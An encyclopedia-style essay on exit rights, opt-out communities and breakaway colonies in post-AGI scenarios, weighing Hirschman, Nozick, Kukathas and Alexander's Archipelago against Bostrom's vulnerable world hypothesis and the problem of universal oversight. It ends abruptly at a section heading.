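# Exit rights, opt-out communities and breakaway colonies in post-AGI worlds

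## What it means to leave, and why it matters after AGI

An exit right is a guarantee that people may leave a community, or a whole political order, whose rules they reject. Emigrants and separatists have claimed versions of it for centuries, but it has a larger role in recent writing about artificial intelligence. Many hopeful visions of life after advanced AI let people who dislike the prevailing arrangements move to a floating city, a self-governing enclave or another star. Many of the same visions are safe only if someone monitors everyone for a few acts that could kill on an enormous scale. A group that leaves may also escape this monitoring, in which case its freedom to leave conflicts with safety.

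Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single agreed definition. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and a co-author use the term for human-level AI systems that can pursue high-level goals on their own, by making long-term plans and carrying them out in the real world. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. A post-AGI scenario describes how people live once such systems exist, whether as a forecast, a proposal or a story. MacAskill complains that almost nobody has worked out a positive one.

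Those who have tried tend to promise both freedom and protection, and for the same reason. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people agree more readily about what counts as disaster than about what counts as flourishing. Nearly every system of values condemns extinction and mass suffering, but hardly any two agree on the good life. A designer who takes this seriously would forbid a short list of catastrophes and leave people wide liberty about everything else, including the liberty to go and live among people who think differently. That liberty keeps people from being trapped in somebody else's utopia, and the survey calls futures that put it at the centre "liberal pluralist".

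In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) traces this picture to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a utopia made up of many different communities. Ramsahoye considers it the closest thing to a consensus on what a good post-AGI society would look like. The consensus is narrow, since Ramsahoye draws it from the writings of effective altruists, rationalists, AI alignment researchers and students of progress, who often read one another's work.

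After AGI, it is harder to let people leave and still protect everyone from catastrophe. Emigration used to be so expensive that few people could attempt it unless somewhere was ready to receive them, and a few thousand people on a remote island could do little damage to anyone else. Cheap machine labour would change both. It could build a town wherever its owners wanted one, but it could also enable a small group to design a pathogen, which is the fear behind what philosophers call the vulnerable world hypothesis.

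### Exit and voice

The standard vocabulary for leaving comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who escaped from Berlin in April 1933, aged 17, and realised only much later how deeply exile had shaped his ideas (Heins 2020). According to his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), discontented members of any organisation can exit, by quitting the firm, party or country, or use voice, by complaining, voting and organising to change things from inside. People who can leave easily have less reason to stay and argue, but a wave of departures can alert those in charge that something is wrong. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to the book, treats being unable either to leave or to speak up as a sign of oppression.

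Eight years later, in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) applied the pair to governments. He argued that a state cannot survive if its citizens can leave with almost no difficulty and routinely do so whenever something displeases them. Ireland and East Germany both acted as though they believed this. Ireland was losing 15 of every thousand residents a year in the late 1950s, and in 1958 its politicians responded with a national economic plan meant to give people reasons to stay. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop a similar outflow to the West.

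Making exit a little easier does not necessarily make rulers more attentive. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a scholarly reassessment prompted by the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, argues that leaders can be expected to respond to discontent when members can leave easily, and also when members cannot leave at all, because they then organise. Leaders have less reason to respond when leaving is possible but difficult. This would probably be the case in a post-AGI order where only the rich or the unusually determined could reach Mars. Some of the most effective critics would go, and everyone else would have to stay without them.

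### Leaving a community and leaving the common order

"Exit" covers several different acts, and people arguing about exit rights often conflate them. The common order is the laws, treaties and institutions that govern a scenario's world. Internal exit means leaving one community for another while staying under that order. A woman who moves from a monastic town to a city of pleasure-seekers changes nearly everything about her life, but the same treaties still bind her and the same inspectors may still visit. External exit means leaving the common order itself, so that its rules no longer apply and its inspectors no longer have authority.

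Hirschman discusses two peoples of central Brazil who illustrate the difference between joining another established group and founding one that answers to nobody. Among the Nambikuara, families who found a chief too demanding, or bad at finding food, left and joined a band with a better one. Among the Kayapó, the losers of a formal duel had to leave the village, and the departing group was apparently willing and able to live on its own. These cases are only a loose parallel to opt-out communities and breakaway colonies, because no larger authority stood over the Nambikuara bands.

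An opt-out community falls between the two. It stays within reach of the common order but is exempt from some or all of its rules. The Amish, Christian communities in North America that restrict modern technology, are a close example. They live on ordinary American land under American criminal law, but since a 1972 Supreme Court decision their children may leave school after the eighth grade. The danger to outsiders depends largely on which rules the exemption covers. They have little to fear from a village that runs its own schools, but more if it can keep everyone else out of its laboratories.

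Members of a breakaway colony go further by moving out of easy reach, at sea or in space, and claiming to govern themselves. The claim matters as much as the distance. Hirschman distinguished emigration, in which people physically move away, from secession, in which a group detaches itself but stays on the same land. A town on Mars that admits the same inspectors as everybody else has made only an internal exit, whereas a province can make an external one without anyone moving, by seceding and expelling the inspectors.

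Both groups and individuals can leave, but a group that leaves, such as a sect, may then prevent its own members from leaving. Ramsahoye describes the extreme case, a world of sealed communities in which migration has become practically impossible, and counts it among the ways a future of many utopias could fail. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* questions whether "exit" keeps a clear meaning even for individuals in the very long run, given populations of digital minds and voyages so long that the destination has become unfamiliar by the time the traveller arrives.

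### Why people would want to go

Some people would leave in order to live with less technology. The stricter Amish communities, for example, own no cars and take no electricity from the public grid. Advanced AI might lead many more people to want this kind of life, since it would change ordinary life far more than the car did. *My favorite depiction of utopia*, which introduces an adapted epilogue to Alexander Wales's long web novel *Worth the Candle*, praises the story for acknowledging that some people, perhaps many, would prefer the world as it was before utopia. This is a novelist's guess, and nobody can say how many such people there would be, but any plan that claims to be for everyone needs a place for them. One reader, commenting on *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, an essay about how to share out the resources of space, expects some humans to remain unenhanced for a million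 years, and asks who could say that they had chosen wrongly.

Others would leave because they want different politics. Praxis Nation's *Singularity Politics*, a manifesto from a group that calls itself the first "Digital Nation", predicts that automation will move $100 trillion in annual wages, and the influence that goes with them, to a handful of AI companies closely tied to the state. It also predicts that governments, which can now leave their aims vague, will have to write them down as instructions if they delegate administration to AI, and that people who lose the argument over the wording may emigrate. Praxis Nation is recruiting, so it has an interest in promoting this forecast.

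The manifesto also says openly that threatening to leave is a good bargaining chip, for instance for technology firms that want relief from regulation. Hirschman saw exit used as leverage in the same way in the capital flight of the 1970s. Eighteenth-century writers such as Montesquieu had welcomed movable wealth because it restrained arbitrary rulers. Two centuries later, its owners were also using it to resist taxes on their own privileges. Political exit can therefore be self-serving without having anything to do with catastrophe.

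The remaining motive is to do what the common order forbids, such as breeding a pathogen or training an AI system more powerful than the rules permit. Only people with this motive leave in order to defect, which means breaking the common rules to gain an advantage that depends on others keeping them. Mere dissent brings no such advantage. A family that gives up electricity, for example, gains nothing from its neighbours keeping theirs. By contrast, a group that secretly trains a forbidden AI benefits from its neighbours' restraint, because it has no rival as long as everyone else holds back. It would lose this advantage if everyone did the same.

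Even if an order stops the defectors and lets only the farmers and the political dissenters leave, people with harmless aims can still open a gap in universal oversight, the monitoring and enforcement that covers every actor able to do catastrophic harm. A community that refuses electronics will very likely refuse sensors, cameras and the inspectors who carry them. Its valley then goes unmonitored, and an outsider could escape oversight by renting a barn there.

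The same community may be unable to defend itself. Hirschman observed that forest peoples who settled their quarrels by walking away were no match for the centralised societies that arose elsewhere. A low-technology enclave might be conquered too, and its conqueror would gain territory that the common order had already agreed to leave alone.

A refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of a plan to make weapons. Political dissenters may turn inspectors away because the inspectors work for a government they distrust, and that distrust can be reasonable. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from a research institute that studies the transition to AGI, argues for strict oversight of every star system people inhabit. But it concedes that nobody should trust a present-day government with such powers, since tools for catching terrorists can also find dissidents.

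Motives also change. The people who founded a colony for its quiet will die or grow bored, and their descendants may want other things. Forethought expects distant star systems to drift away from their parent civilisations, and concludes that across billions of galaxies some are statistically certain to become dangerous. Because that argument depends on enormous numbers, it gives little idea of the risk from a single colony, which might be tiny. But it does weaken the case for permitting a colony solely because its founders have good character.

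### Fifty thousand people ask to leave

In a hypothetical case set some years after AGI, a common order inspects all large computing sites and biological laboratories. It resembles the order in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended scenario in which the United States and China audit each other's data centres and monitor the zones where AI drives industry. Fifty thousand people apply to leave, all using the same form. Most of them want farms, handicrafts and no talking machines. Several thousand want their own constitution, and perhaps twenty want a laboratory that no inspector will ever visit.

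A lack of money need not stop them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary of that scenario, the yearly payment to each citizen reaches $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation. At that rate, the 50,000 would together receive $80 billion a year.

A group that wants to leave might consider three destinations. The nearest is a floating city on the high seas, which ships and aircraft could reach within days. It might become an opt-out community that admits inspectors to a few buildings and runs the rest of its affairs itself, or a breakaway colony that admits none. The second is Mars, which takes more than half a year to reach with present-day rockets. A radio message takes between about three and 22 minutes each way, depending on where the planets are. The most distant is a colony at another star. Even from the nearest star, a report of a violation would take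 more than four years to reach Earth, and a reply would take just as long.

The authorities could sort the applicants by motive, but the twenty have a strong reason to lie, and even if a farmer is honest, his grandchildren may not farm. The authorities will therefore have to base any conditions more on what the departing group is able to do, and who can check, than on what its members say they want.

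The question is which kinds of exit a stable order can allow, and on what conditions. "Stable" here means that the order keeps preventing catastrophic acts, by those who leave as well as those who stay, for as long as anyone can commit them. Forethought holds that colonists should not have permission to "set off into the unknown and entirely self-govern". That would rule out the distant star if the 50,000 insisted on full independence there. But it leaves open how the authorities should treat a floating city that will accept an inspector twice a year, or a Martian town that wants its own courts and schools and will let outsiders count its computers.

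## The authority that a right to leave depends on

The authorities could keep all fifty thousand applicants inside the common order and still offer them a lot of freedom. The farmers could join a farming community, the political dissenters could found a town with its own constitution, and anyone who regretted the choice could move again. Somebody would have to keep a way out of every community, including those whose leaders would rather close it, so this kind of internal exit may need more government than it first seems to. Robert Nozick, Chandran Kukathas and Scott Alexander each designed a world of many communities, and they disagree about how much power this takes.

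### Three designs

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) describes a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world, inhabitants included, by imagining it. The inhabitants can do the same and leave for the worlds they imagine. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would prefer and that they believe would last. A stable world therefore contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in a world of their own, since they would already have left. A tyrant cannot keep his subjects, because all of them would gain by moving to the same world without him.

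By the same reasoning, ordinary members have bargaining power. A community will admit a newcomer only if it values his presence at least as much as what it gives him. If it offers him much less than he is worth to it, a rival community can offer more, so competition pushes his reward up towards the full value of his contribution. Exit also helps people discover what a good community is like. Nozick doubts that anyone could design one in advance, and would rather let people try many and leave the ones that disappoint them.

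In the real world, Nozick's "framework" is a wide range of communities that people may enter if the members admit them and leave if they wish. A community may impose strict rules on its members, such as censoring books, regulating sex or making everyone share their income. The central authority prevents communities from invading one another or seizing people and property, settles disputes that they cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. It may not make people take an information course or wait before they join an unusual new community. Nozick recognises that communities will affect their neighbours but gives no rule for these spillovers, which would presumably reach the central authority as disputes. He holds that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, even if their elders would rather they did not hear of a sexually free community a hundred miles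 away.

In *The liberal archipelago*, the political theorist Kukathas (2003) gives central authority a far smaller role. He takes freedom of association as the fundamental principle of a free society and proposes competing and overlapping jurisdictions instead of a hierarchy with one authority at the top. Baccarini and Perhat (2021) summarise and criticise his rules in *Living According to Conscience*. Under these rules, anyone may leave a community, and no community may enslave its members or physically coerce them. Communities must tolerate one another, which rules out aggression, but no single authority over the whole archipelago exists to intervene against an aggressor. Toleration also does little to resolve spillovers. If one community pollutes a river that another drinks from, each can claim to be managing its own affairs.

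Kukathas admits that female genital mutilation could continue under the order he defends, and that it would leave children "at the mercy of their groups". He accepts this because he does not trust states to decide what is morally right for people with different ethical standards.

Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) describes the most active central authority of the three. Even a hostile reply, *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, grants that it is one of the blog's defining posts. In the post, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. The colonies share a central government, UniGov, and all contribute to its army. The army crushes any community that invades another and can force one to stop emitting carbon that endangers the rest. UniGov also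 protects communities from unwanted media, so nobody may broadcast into a religious town against its wishes or bring televisions to people who have given up technology.

Any resident who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and collect a free ticket. If a community tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov burns the city. Strict laws govern how parents raise children, and every child must take a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains how to ask to leave. Alexander also worries about families who use a community's expensive schools and then leave before paying for anyone else's. UniGov might charge them higher taxes in their new home, and perhaps keep the money rather than pass it to the old community, so that people don't have to subsidise a town that oppressed them.

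### What a guarantee of exit involves

None of these authorities could tell whether exit was working by counting how many people left. In *The framework for utopia*, a study of Nozick's argument, Bader points out that people may stay in a community they dislike because moving costs too much or because someone forces them to. If nobody leaves a community, its residents may be content or trapped. To tell which, an authority has to find out whether they know of alternatives, can afford to move and are physically free to go.

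Kukathas requires people to know very little about their options to count as free to leave. He counts Fatima, a village wife and mother who has never rejected the life she leads, as free even if she has no idea that she could leave. Baccarini and Perhat reply with Meliha, whose community gives women no rights except the right to leave. She finds her life there outrageous but stays because her community has led her to believe she has no alternative. Nobody uses force on her, so by Kukathas's standard her exit is open. An authority that wanted to apply a higher standard would have to look at what the schools teach and which outside sources the community blocks, and then question people like Meliha out of their husbands' hearing.

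If Meliha heard of somewhere better, the journey might kill her, and she would arrive with no idea how to support herself. Kukathas answers that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises a worker's pay gives her more to lose by quitting but does not wrong her. The comparison fails because a pay rise improves the worker's life if she stays, whereas a community that denies girls an education makes it harder for them to support themselves if they leave. A citizen's payment as generous as the one in *AI 2040* would cover most fares, but it would help Meliha only if she received it herself, so an inspector would have to check who controls her account.

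Communities may also have real claims on people who leave. Nozick mentions a member whom the others educated in return for a promise to use the skills at home, a parent with family obligations, and an offender whom the community wants to punish. He leaves these cases open. Any of them could become a pretext for blocking exit, since a community could bill every departing member for an education or accuse her of theft. Only an outsider with access to the accounts and the evidence could tell a fair claim from an invented one.

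A community can change after someone has lived there for decades. Nozick suggests that people who join should insist on a contract that compensates them if the community departs from its original form. They could then use the money to leave. Such a contract might protect a careful adult who joins, but not someone born there, who never negotiated one.

Guards and locked gates are much easier to detect than a threat against an emigrant's mother, which nobody outside the family may know about. UniGov's promise to punish such threats means little unless it can investigate them. Some pressure involves no threat of violence. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) imagines a private association that shuns one family and then shuns any white person who refuses to join in. The result resembles apartheid, and some people have no practical way to escape the group, even though every member is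 merely choosing whom to associate with and nobody has broken a rule.

People also need somewhere to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* discusses a right to exclude alongside the right to exit, and the two can conflict. If every community may turn applicants away, a person rejected by all of them can leave only in theory. Alexander's solution is a capital city, run by UniGov, that must accept everyone. People who dislike all the existing communities need land for a new one, and he acknowledges that the real world lacks his archipelago's vast empty frontier.

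Internal exit therefore depends on an order that communities cannot leave. If a community could expel the inspectors and teachers whenever it liked, its members would have a right to leave only as long as its leaders allowed it. The communities whose members most needed the guarantee would have the most reason to withdraw from it. Nozick believes people may opt out of many of a nation's requirements, such as redistribution, but he makes no such allowance for the framework itself. When he asks whether people could replace it with a compulsory one, he answers that "the framework should be fixed as voluntary".

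Nozick would, however, let an individual sell himself into slavery and so permanently give up the right to leave. If everyone did this, he writes, the framework would stop operating until the next generation came of age. Those children would not have agreed to this, so someone would still have to be there to protect them. Likewise, even if every adult among the fifty thousand agreed to found a fully independent colony, their exit could leave their grandchildren without a right to leave. This is a reason to keep a colony under the common order even if it poses no danger to outsiders.

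### Whether a weaker centre would do

People have often left communities without any authority to help them. Nambikuara families, for example, needed no inspector to leave one chief for another. Kukathas can fairly reply that exit does not always need a central guarantor. But without one, exit depends on circumstances, and a chief with AI surveillance and control of the food supply could stop people from leaving, even if they had been free to do so for centuries.

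Even Kukathas's short list of prohibitions needs enforcement. If a community enslaves someone and the neighbours intervene, they have to enter it, decide what happened and overpower the offenders. A group of neighbours that can do this reliably is effectively a central authority. Kukathas might accept that, since Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) says he sympathises with some forms of anarchism but does not reject every role for a state.

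Kukathas allows a majority to keep dissenters ignorant because the majority has a conscience too. Baccarini and Perhat ask why conscience could not then also justify stopping members from leaving, or invading a neighbour whose practices seem sinful. To rule these out, Kukathas has to place exit and toleration above the conscience of communities that reject both. When two consciences clash within a group, he would separate the sides, though he accepts that no fundamental right settles the terms. Somebody would have to set those terms, and the weaker side would have little reason to trust the stronger to do it.

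Kukathas's better defence is that a strong central authority may do more harm than the communities it polices. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, fears that without effective exit or regulation the archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase Kukathas himself quotes, but agrees with him that states have a history of failed interventions. Kukathas can therefore escape the argument, but only by accepting that some people may be unable to leave. He never promised otherwise, so his position is coherent, but it is of little use to designers of post-AGI futures who rely on exit to protect everyone.

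The philosopher Michael Otsuka has tried to keep the archipelago and restore the guarantee. In his version, as Baccarini and Perhat describe it, even a theocracy must educate its young people well enough to choose another society and live decently there, and the division into communities must not create unequal opportunities for welfare. Otsuka admits that these duties could threaten a community's survival. Its leaders would have good reason to neglect the duties, and Baccarini and Perhat ask who could rightfully stop them. They prefer a constitutional liberal state. Their argument establishes the need for an outside enforcer, but is less convincing that the enforcer must be a full liberal state, since a narrower body such as UniGov could also inspect schools.

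### People who cannot leave

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made the best-known objection to relying on exit. In her 2002 article *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, she argued that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn to defer to others. By adulthood a woman may have neither money nor qualifications, and may find leaving unthinkable. She may also have less influence within the group, because leaders have less reason to listen to someone who cannot credibly threaten to leave.

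The best reply is that Okin's objection applies to exit without support. A centre that educates every girl, pays her fare and guarantees her somewhere to live would remove much of what holds her back. Even women who stayed might benefit, since Alexander expects oppressors to offer better terms once enough of their workers have left. He also cautions that few Americans move to Canada, or even to another state, for political reasons. Both moves are fairly easy, but their homes, friends, families and jobs keep them where they are.

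A free ticket does nothing about attachments like these, and a mother who would have to leave her children behind may be unable to use it. The reply therefore works best when the obstacles to leaving are ignorance and poverty. It is also a large concession to Okin, since the centre has to take an interest in how communities bring up girls long before any girl asks to leave.

A small child cannot leave by herself, even with support, so somebody else has to decide for her. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* describes Nozick's framework as serving people as rational agents, and a toddler is not yet one. Norton would let the state remove a child whose parents fall below minimal standards of care, and intervene for adults who cannot make and act on informed choices. To leave, an adult with dementia or a severe disability may need a carer who will come along,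 or a new one at the destination.

It is harder to say what a community owes to healthy, well-loved children who know nothing of the outside world. Baccarini and Perhat argue that parents who keep a child ignorant protect their own freedom of conscience by restricting hers, since she will one day have convictions too. Parents can reply that every upbringing closes off some ways of life, and that a government class may be another kind of indoctrination. Alexander wants the class to teach a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", but doesn't explain who would decide what counts as one. The American compromise with the Amish, which requires eight years of school, gives parents much of what they want but might not equip anyone for life in a post-AGI city.

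Digital minds, meaning conscious beings that exist as software, could depend on their hosts more than any child depends on its parents. A community that owned the computers could pause its digital members, copy them, edit their memories or decide what they wanted in the first place. Nozick met this last problem in his imaginary worlds, where a creator could imagine people who most wanted to live in his world as it was, even as abject slaves. No rival world could tempt them away. Nozick therefore barred creators from imagining a world whose description logically implies that its inhabitants prefer it, or one whose history the creator knows will cause them to prefer it.

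Nozick did not need this rule for the real world because, as he notes, nobody there can create all the people they would like to exist. AI may change that. Ramsahoye warns that states could manufacture members whose values are designed to fit, and who therefore never want to leave. A right to leave would not protect these members, and it would prove little if they said they were content.

In an example from Baccarini and Perhat, an intelligence agency hides evidence from a judge, who then condemns someone in good faith. She follows her own best judgement, but the outcome reflects the agency's will. A mind with installed desires is in a similar position. It is hard to say where manipulation begins, though, because human parents also shape what their children want.

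A digital mind that wanted to leave would need someone to transfer its files to outside hardware and pay to run them. If the community kept the original after the files were copied, one version of the mind would be free and another still captive, a problem human emigrants never face. The community might also claim to own the code that the mind was asking to take with it.

### What an inspector would have to see

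A ban on slavery and torture, such as the one in *AI 2040*, is comparatively easy to check in a human town. An inspector can count the residents, examine injuries, see whether doors lock from the outside and talk to people alone. If the possible victims are software, she would need to know about every computer in the community that could run a mind, including hidden ones. She could estimate the amount of computing from electricity use and heat, but she might not be able to tell from outside whether a data centre was running tortured minds or forecasting the weather.

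She would therefore need to see the programs unencrypted and while they were running, and match them against the hardware to be sure nothing was missing. She would also need records of how the owners had trained and edited each mind, to judge whether it worked without complaint because someone had made it that way. Private interviews would help only if she could be sure the owners had not altered the mind beforehand and would not punish it, or a copy of it, afterwards.

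Inspection is harder when minds run fast. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through about 500 years between two visits six months apart. Its owners could create, torture and delete it in that time and leave nothing for the next inspector to find. Inspectors would have to rely on continuous monitoring between visits, or on logs that the owners could not edit.

Even with perfect access, inspectors could not be sure which programs can suffer, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in software. The centre would therefore need a rule for doubtful cases. A broad rule would have inspectors examining a great deal of ordinary computing, but narrowing it might miss victims. If the community's own citizens were digital, inspectors would have to read their minds to protect them, which is far more intrusive than counting computers or looking for a pathogen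 laboratory.

### Open borders and lasting cultures

An authority that keeps people free to move also affects which cultures survive. Ramsahoye analyses this effect in terms of how well a culture passes its way of life on to newcomers and the next generation, and how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Combining the extremes of these two variables gives four possible futures.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
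|---|---|---|
| **Cultures persist** | Communities keep their ways of life, but their members cannot get out | Many distinct cultures last, and people move among them |
| **Cultures fade** | Stagnation everywhere, with no outside influence to end it | One culture spreads and absorbs all the others |

Ramsahoye hopes for lasting cultures with open borders, but it may be hard to have both. In the article's subsection on the "symmetry problem", contributor Aaron Aggarwal explains that the filters and border controls that stop one culture from taking over the others also trap people and suppress dissent. Removing them exposes the community to takeover again. A good outcome needs barriers that keep out some influences and admit others, and Aggarwal leaves open whether such barriers are possible.

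The typology sorts possibilities but doesn't measure which future is likely. The Amish have kept a distinct culture for generations inside an open country, so open borders don't necessarily dissolve a community, though limits on schooling may be part of the reason. UniGov attempts a selective barrier by keeping out unwanted broadcasts but requiring one class and one embassy. Where a regime blocks exit altogether, Ramsahoye would allow targeted, non-violent intervention to dismantle it. This is milder than burning the city, but it still overrides the community's sovereignty.

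### Spillovers and the power of the centre

Alexander gives UniGov rules about carbon, broadcasts and families that avoid school taxes, so the objection that Archipelago ignores spillovers and power is only half right. But he doesn't provide a way to decide what counts as harm. Earlier in the same post, he distinguishes a strict principle, under which governments may forbid little besides violence and theft, from a loose one that also covers indirect damage, such as tobacco advertising that leads more people to smoke.

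Alexander warns that the loose harm principle reopens the old disputes over how other people should live, because arguments about indirect harm never end. But carbon emissions harm people only indirectly, and a dangerous laboratory harms no one directly until something escapes from it, so UniGov could not limit itself to the strict principle. The arguments he hoped to end by separating people would continue in the capital, where the winners would command an army and write lessons for every child.

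He answers the problem of power by imagining citizens who are proud of UniGov because it lets them stay different. Nozick asks how to keep a central authority to its proper role, then leaves the question to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. That may be enough for an authority that mostly prevents invasions, but it is less satisfactory for one that inspects schools, checks bank accounts and reads software.

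Members of a bad community can move to another, but they cannot leave the common order, so they can only use voice against it. They may organise, as *Taking Voice Seriously* expects people with no way out to do, but that will be hard if the authority that monitors every community for barriers to leaving also watches for opposition to itself.

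## When one community outside oversight is enough

The danger from one community outside oversight depends on what the available technology can do and on whether everyone else's precautions still work without that community. If the worst it could do were to ruin its own valley, outsiders would have little to fear. They would have much more to fear if it could start a pandemic, even if every other community admitted inspectors.

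### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

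Bostrom imagines a history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could close physics departments or confiscate glass, but the secret would leak or someone would rediscover it, and many cities would burn. Bostrom considers it luck that a real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

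Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

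Three features define the semi-anarchic condition. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

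Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability. In Type-1, which includes the glass-and-battery bomb, mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups. In Type-2a, powerful actors such as states have strong incentives to use a devastating technology, for example because whoever strikes first survives. In Type-2b, a great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the total is devastating, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, people adopt a technology in good faith and are accidentally ruined by a hidden risk.

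Two Type-1 cases show why a single group can matter so much. In the first, five semi-skilled people can build a bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year, and most cities would probably survive. In the second, the same team could instead use the year to make a biological agent that would kill billions after release at a single point. Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years in the second case, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed.

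Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them incomplete. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Changing people's motives would also achieve little unless it reached almost everyone. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to devastate civilisation, might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them a new technology would need to do it. The number could be one or many thousands. If it is about equally likely to fall within each power of ten, over a range of three to six powers, halving the residual lowers the number of willing people by only 0.3 of a power, which is 5% to 10% of the range.

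The remaining option is policing reliable enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing for mass destruction. Bostrom's most intrusive example is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers respond to suspicious activity. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He argues that if a single malicious use of some biological technology could kill billions, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" failed to adopt continuous surveillance or another mechanism that prevented misuse with near-perfect reliability. He compares a state that refused, even out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

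By this reasoning, a breakaway colony would bring back the semi-anarchic condition on its own territory, however well the common order policed everywhere else. But allowing for other mechanisms leaves room for some kinds of exit. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA as a service, so nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. A farming village with no such machine could then refuse cameras without weakening this protection. A colony with its own automated factories might build the machine itself, so the authorities would need another way to check on the colony.

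### How far to trust the hypothesis

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't. As far as he can tell, no civilisation has ever destroyed itself with its own invention, but that could be luck. The apparent absence of alien civilisations might suggest that they tend to destroy themselves. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied in 1978 that "such despair" was premature, and Nielsen (2023) opens a set of notes on Bostrom's hypothesis with this reply.

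The best-known objection is that the surveillance might do more harm than it prevents, since it could also keep a tyranny in power. Bostrom concedes this and does not try to settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks. He claims only that the hypothesis gives an additional reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

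Critics also argue that heavy policing, even if well meant, may radicalise people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom's reasoning about motives suggests that if halving the residual would do little to lower the risk, doubling it should do little to raise it, and effective policing could more than offset the increase. The objection is stronger against policing that is harsh enough to radicalise people but not effective enough to catch them.

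Others doubt that anyone could end the semi-anarchic condition. Nobody seems able to today, but a post-AGI order might be. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, argues that if AI progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI might effectively become a world government. The note also warns that to prevent this, excluded countries might steal the AI, take shortcuts on safety or launch strikes. It therefore recommends credibly assuring those countries that nobody will violate their sovereignty.

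Such assurances are hard to reconcile with Bostrom's demand that every state be policed. The order could promise to leave a country's laws and taxes alone while reserving a right to inspect its laboratories, but the country would have to trust the inspectors not to go beyond that.

Bostrom argues against waiting for a black ball to appear before inspecting anyone, because the authorities could have only hours or days of warning, and a reliable system would take many years to build. He suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave it mostly idle, although he admits that its existence alone may make oppression more likely. For an opt-out community, the equivalent would be a permanent right of entry that inspectors seldom used.

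### Protections that fail with the first defector

Economists have a way of describing how much depends on each participant. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a public good, meaning a benefit that everyone shares, need not equal the sum of what individuals contribute. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everybody, so each person "has a veto on the total". Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. In a 1985 correction to one of the article's diagrams, he wrote the weakest-link rule as

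X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is the amount available to all. A sea wall around a low island works in this way if each household builds the stretch along its own land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, however high the neighbours have built.

| What decides the level of protection | Example | If one community drops out |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of contributions | Cutting carbon emissions | Everyone is slightly worse off |
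| Whether enough people contribute in every area | Immunity to measles | Outbreaks can start in that community and spread |
| The smallest contribution | Preventing the release of a pathogen that nobody can contain | Everyone may lose their protection |
| The largest contribution | Discovering a vaccine | Nothing changes, if someone else discovers it |

Bostrom's Type-2b example resembles the first row. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, and he notes that an order can tolerate a few polluters who escape the rules. A common order could therefore exempt a small community from its carbon limits, as long as it did not exempt too many. In the third row, it could not safely exempt even one community from the relevant rules.

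People may be less inclined to shirk when they know everything depends on them. On the island, a household that neglects its wall floods its own home too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding (leaving the work to others) would be rarest under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Their experiments strongly confirmed this.

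This gives some hope that most communities would police themselves against a pathogen that could reach them. It gives much less if the defectors want an outbreak, don't believe one will happen, or live where it can't reach them. A colony on Mars, for example, might survive a plague it released on Earth.

### Measles in West Texas

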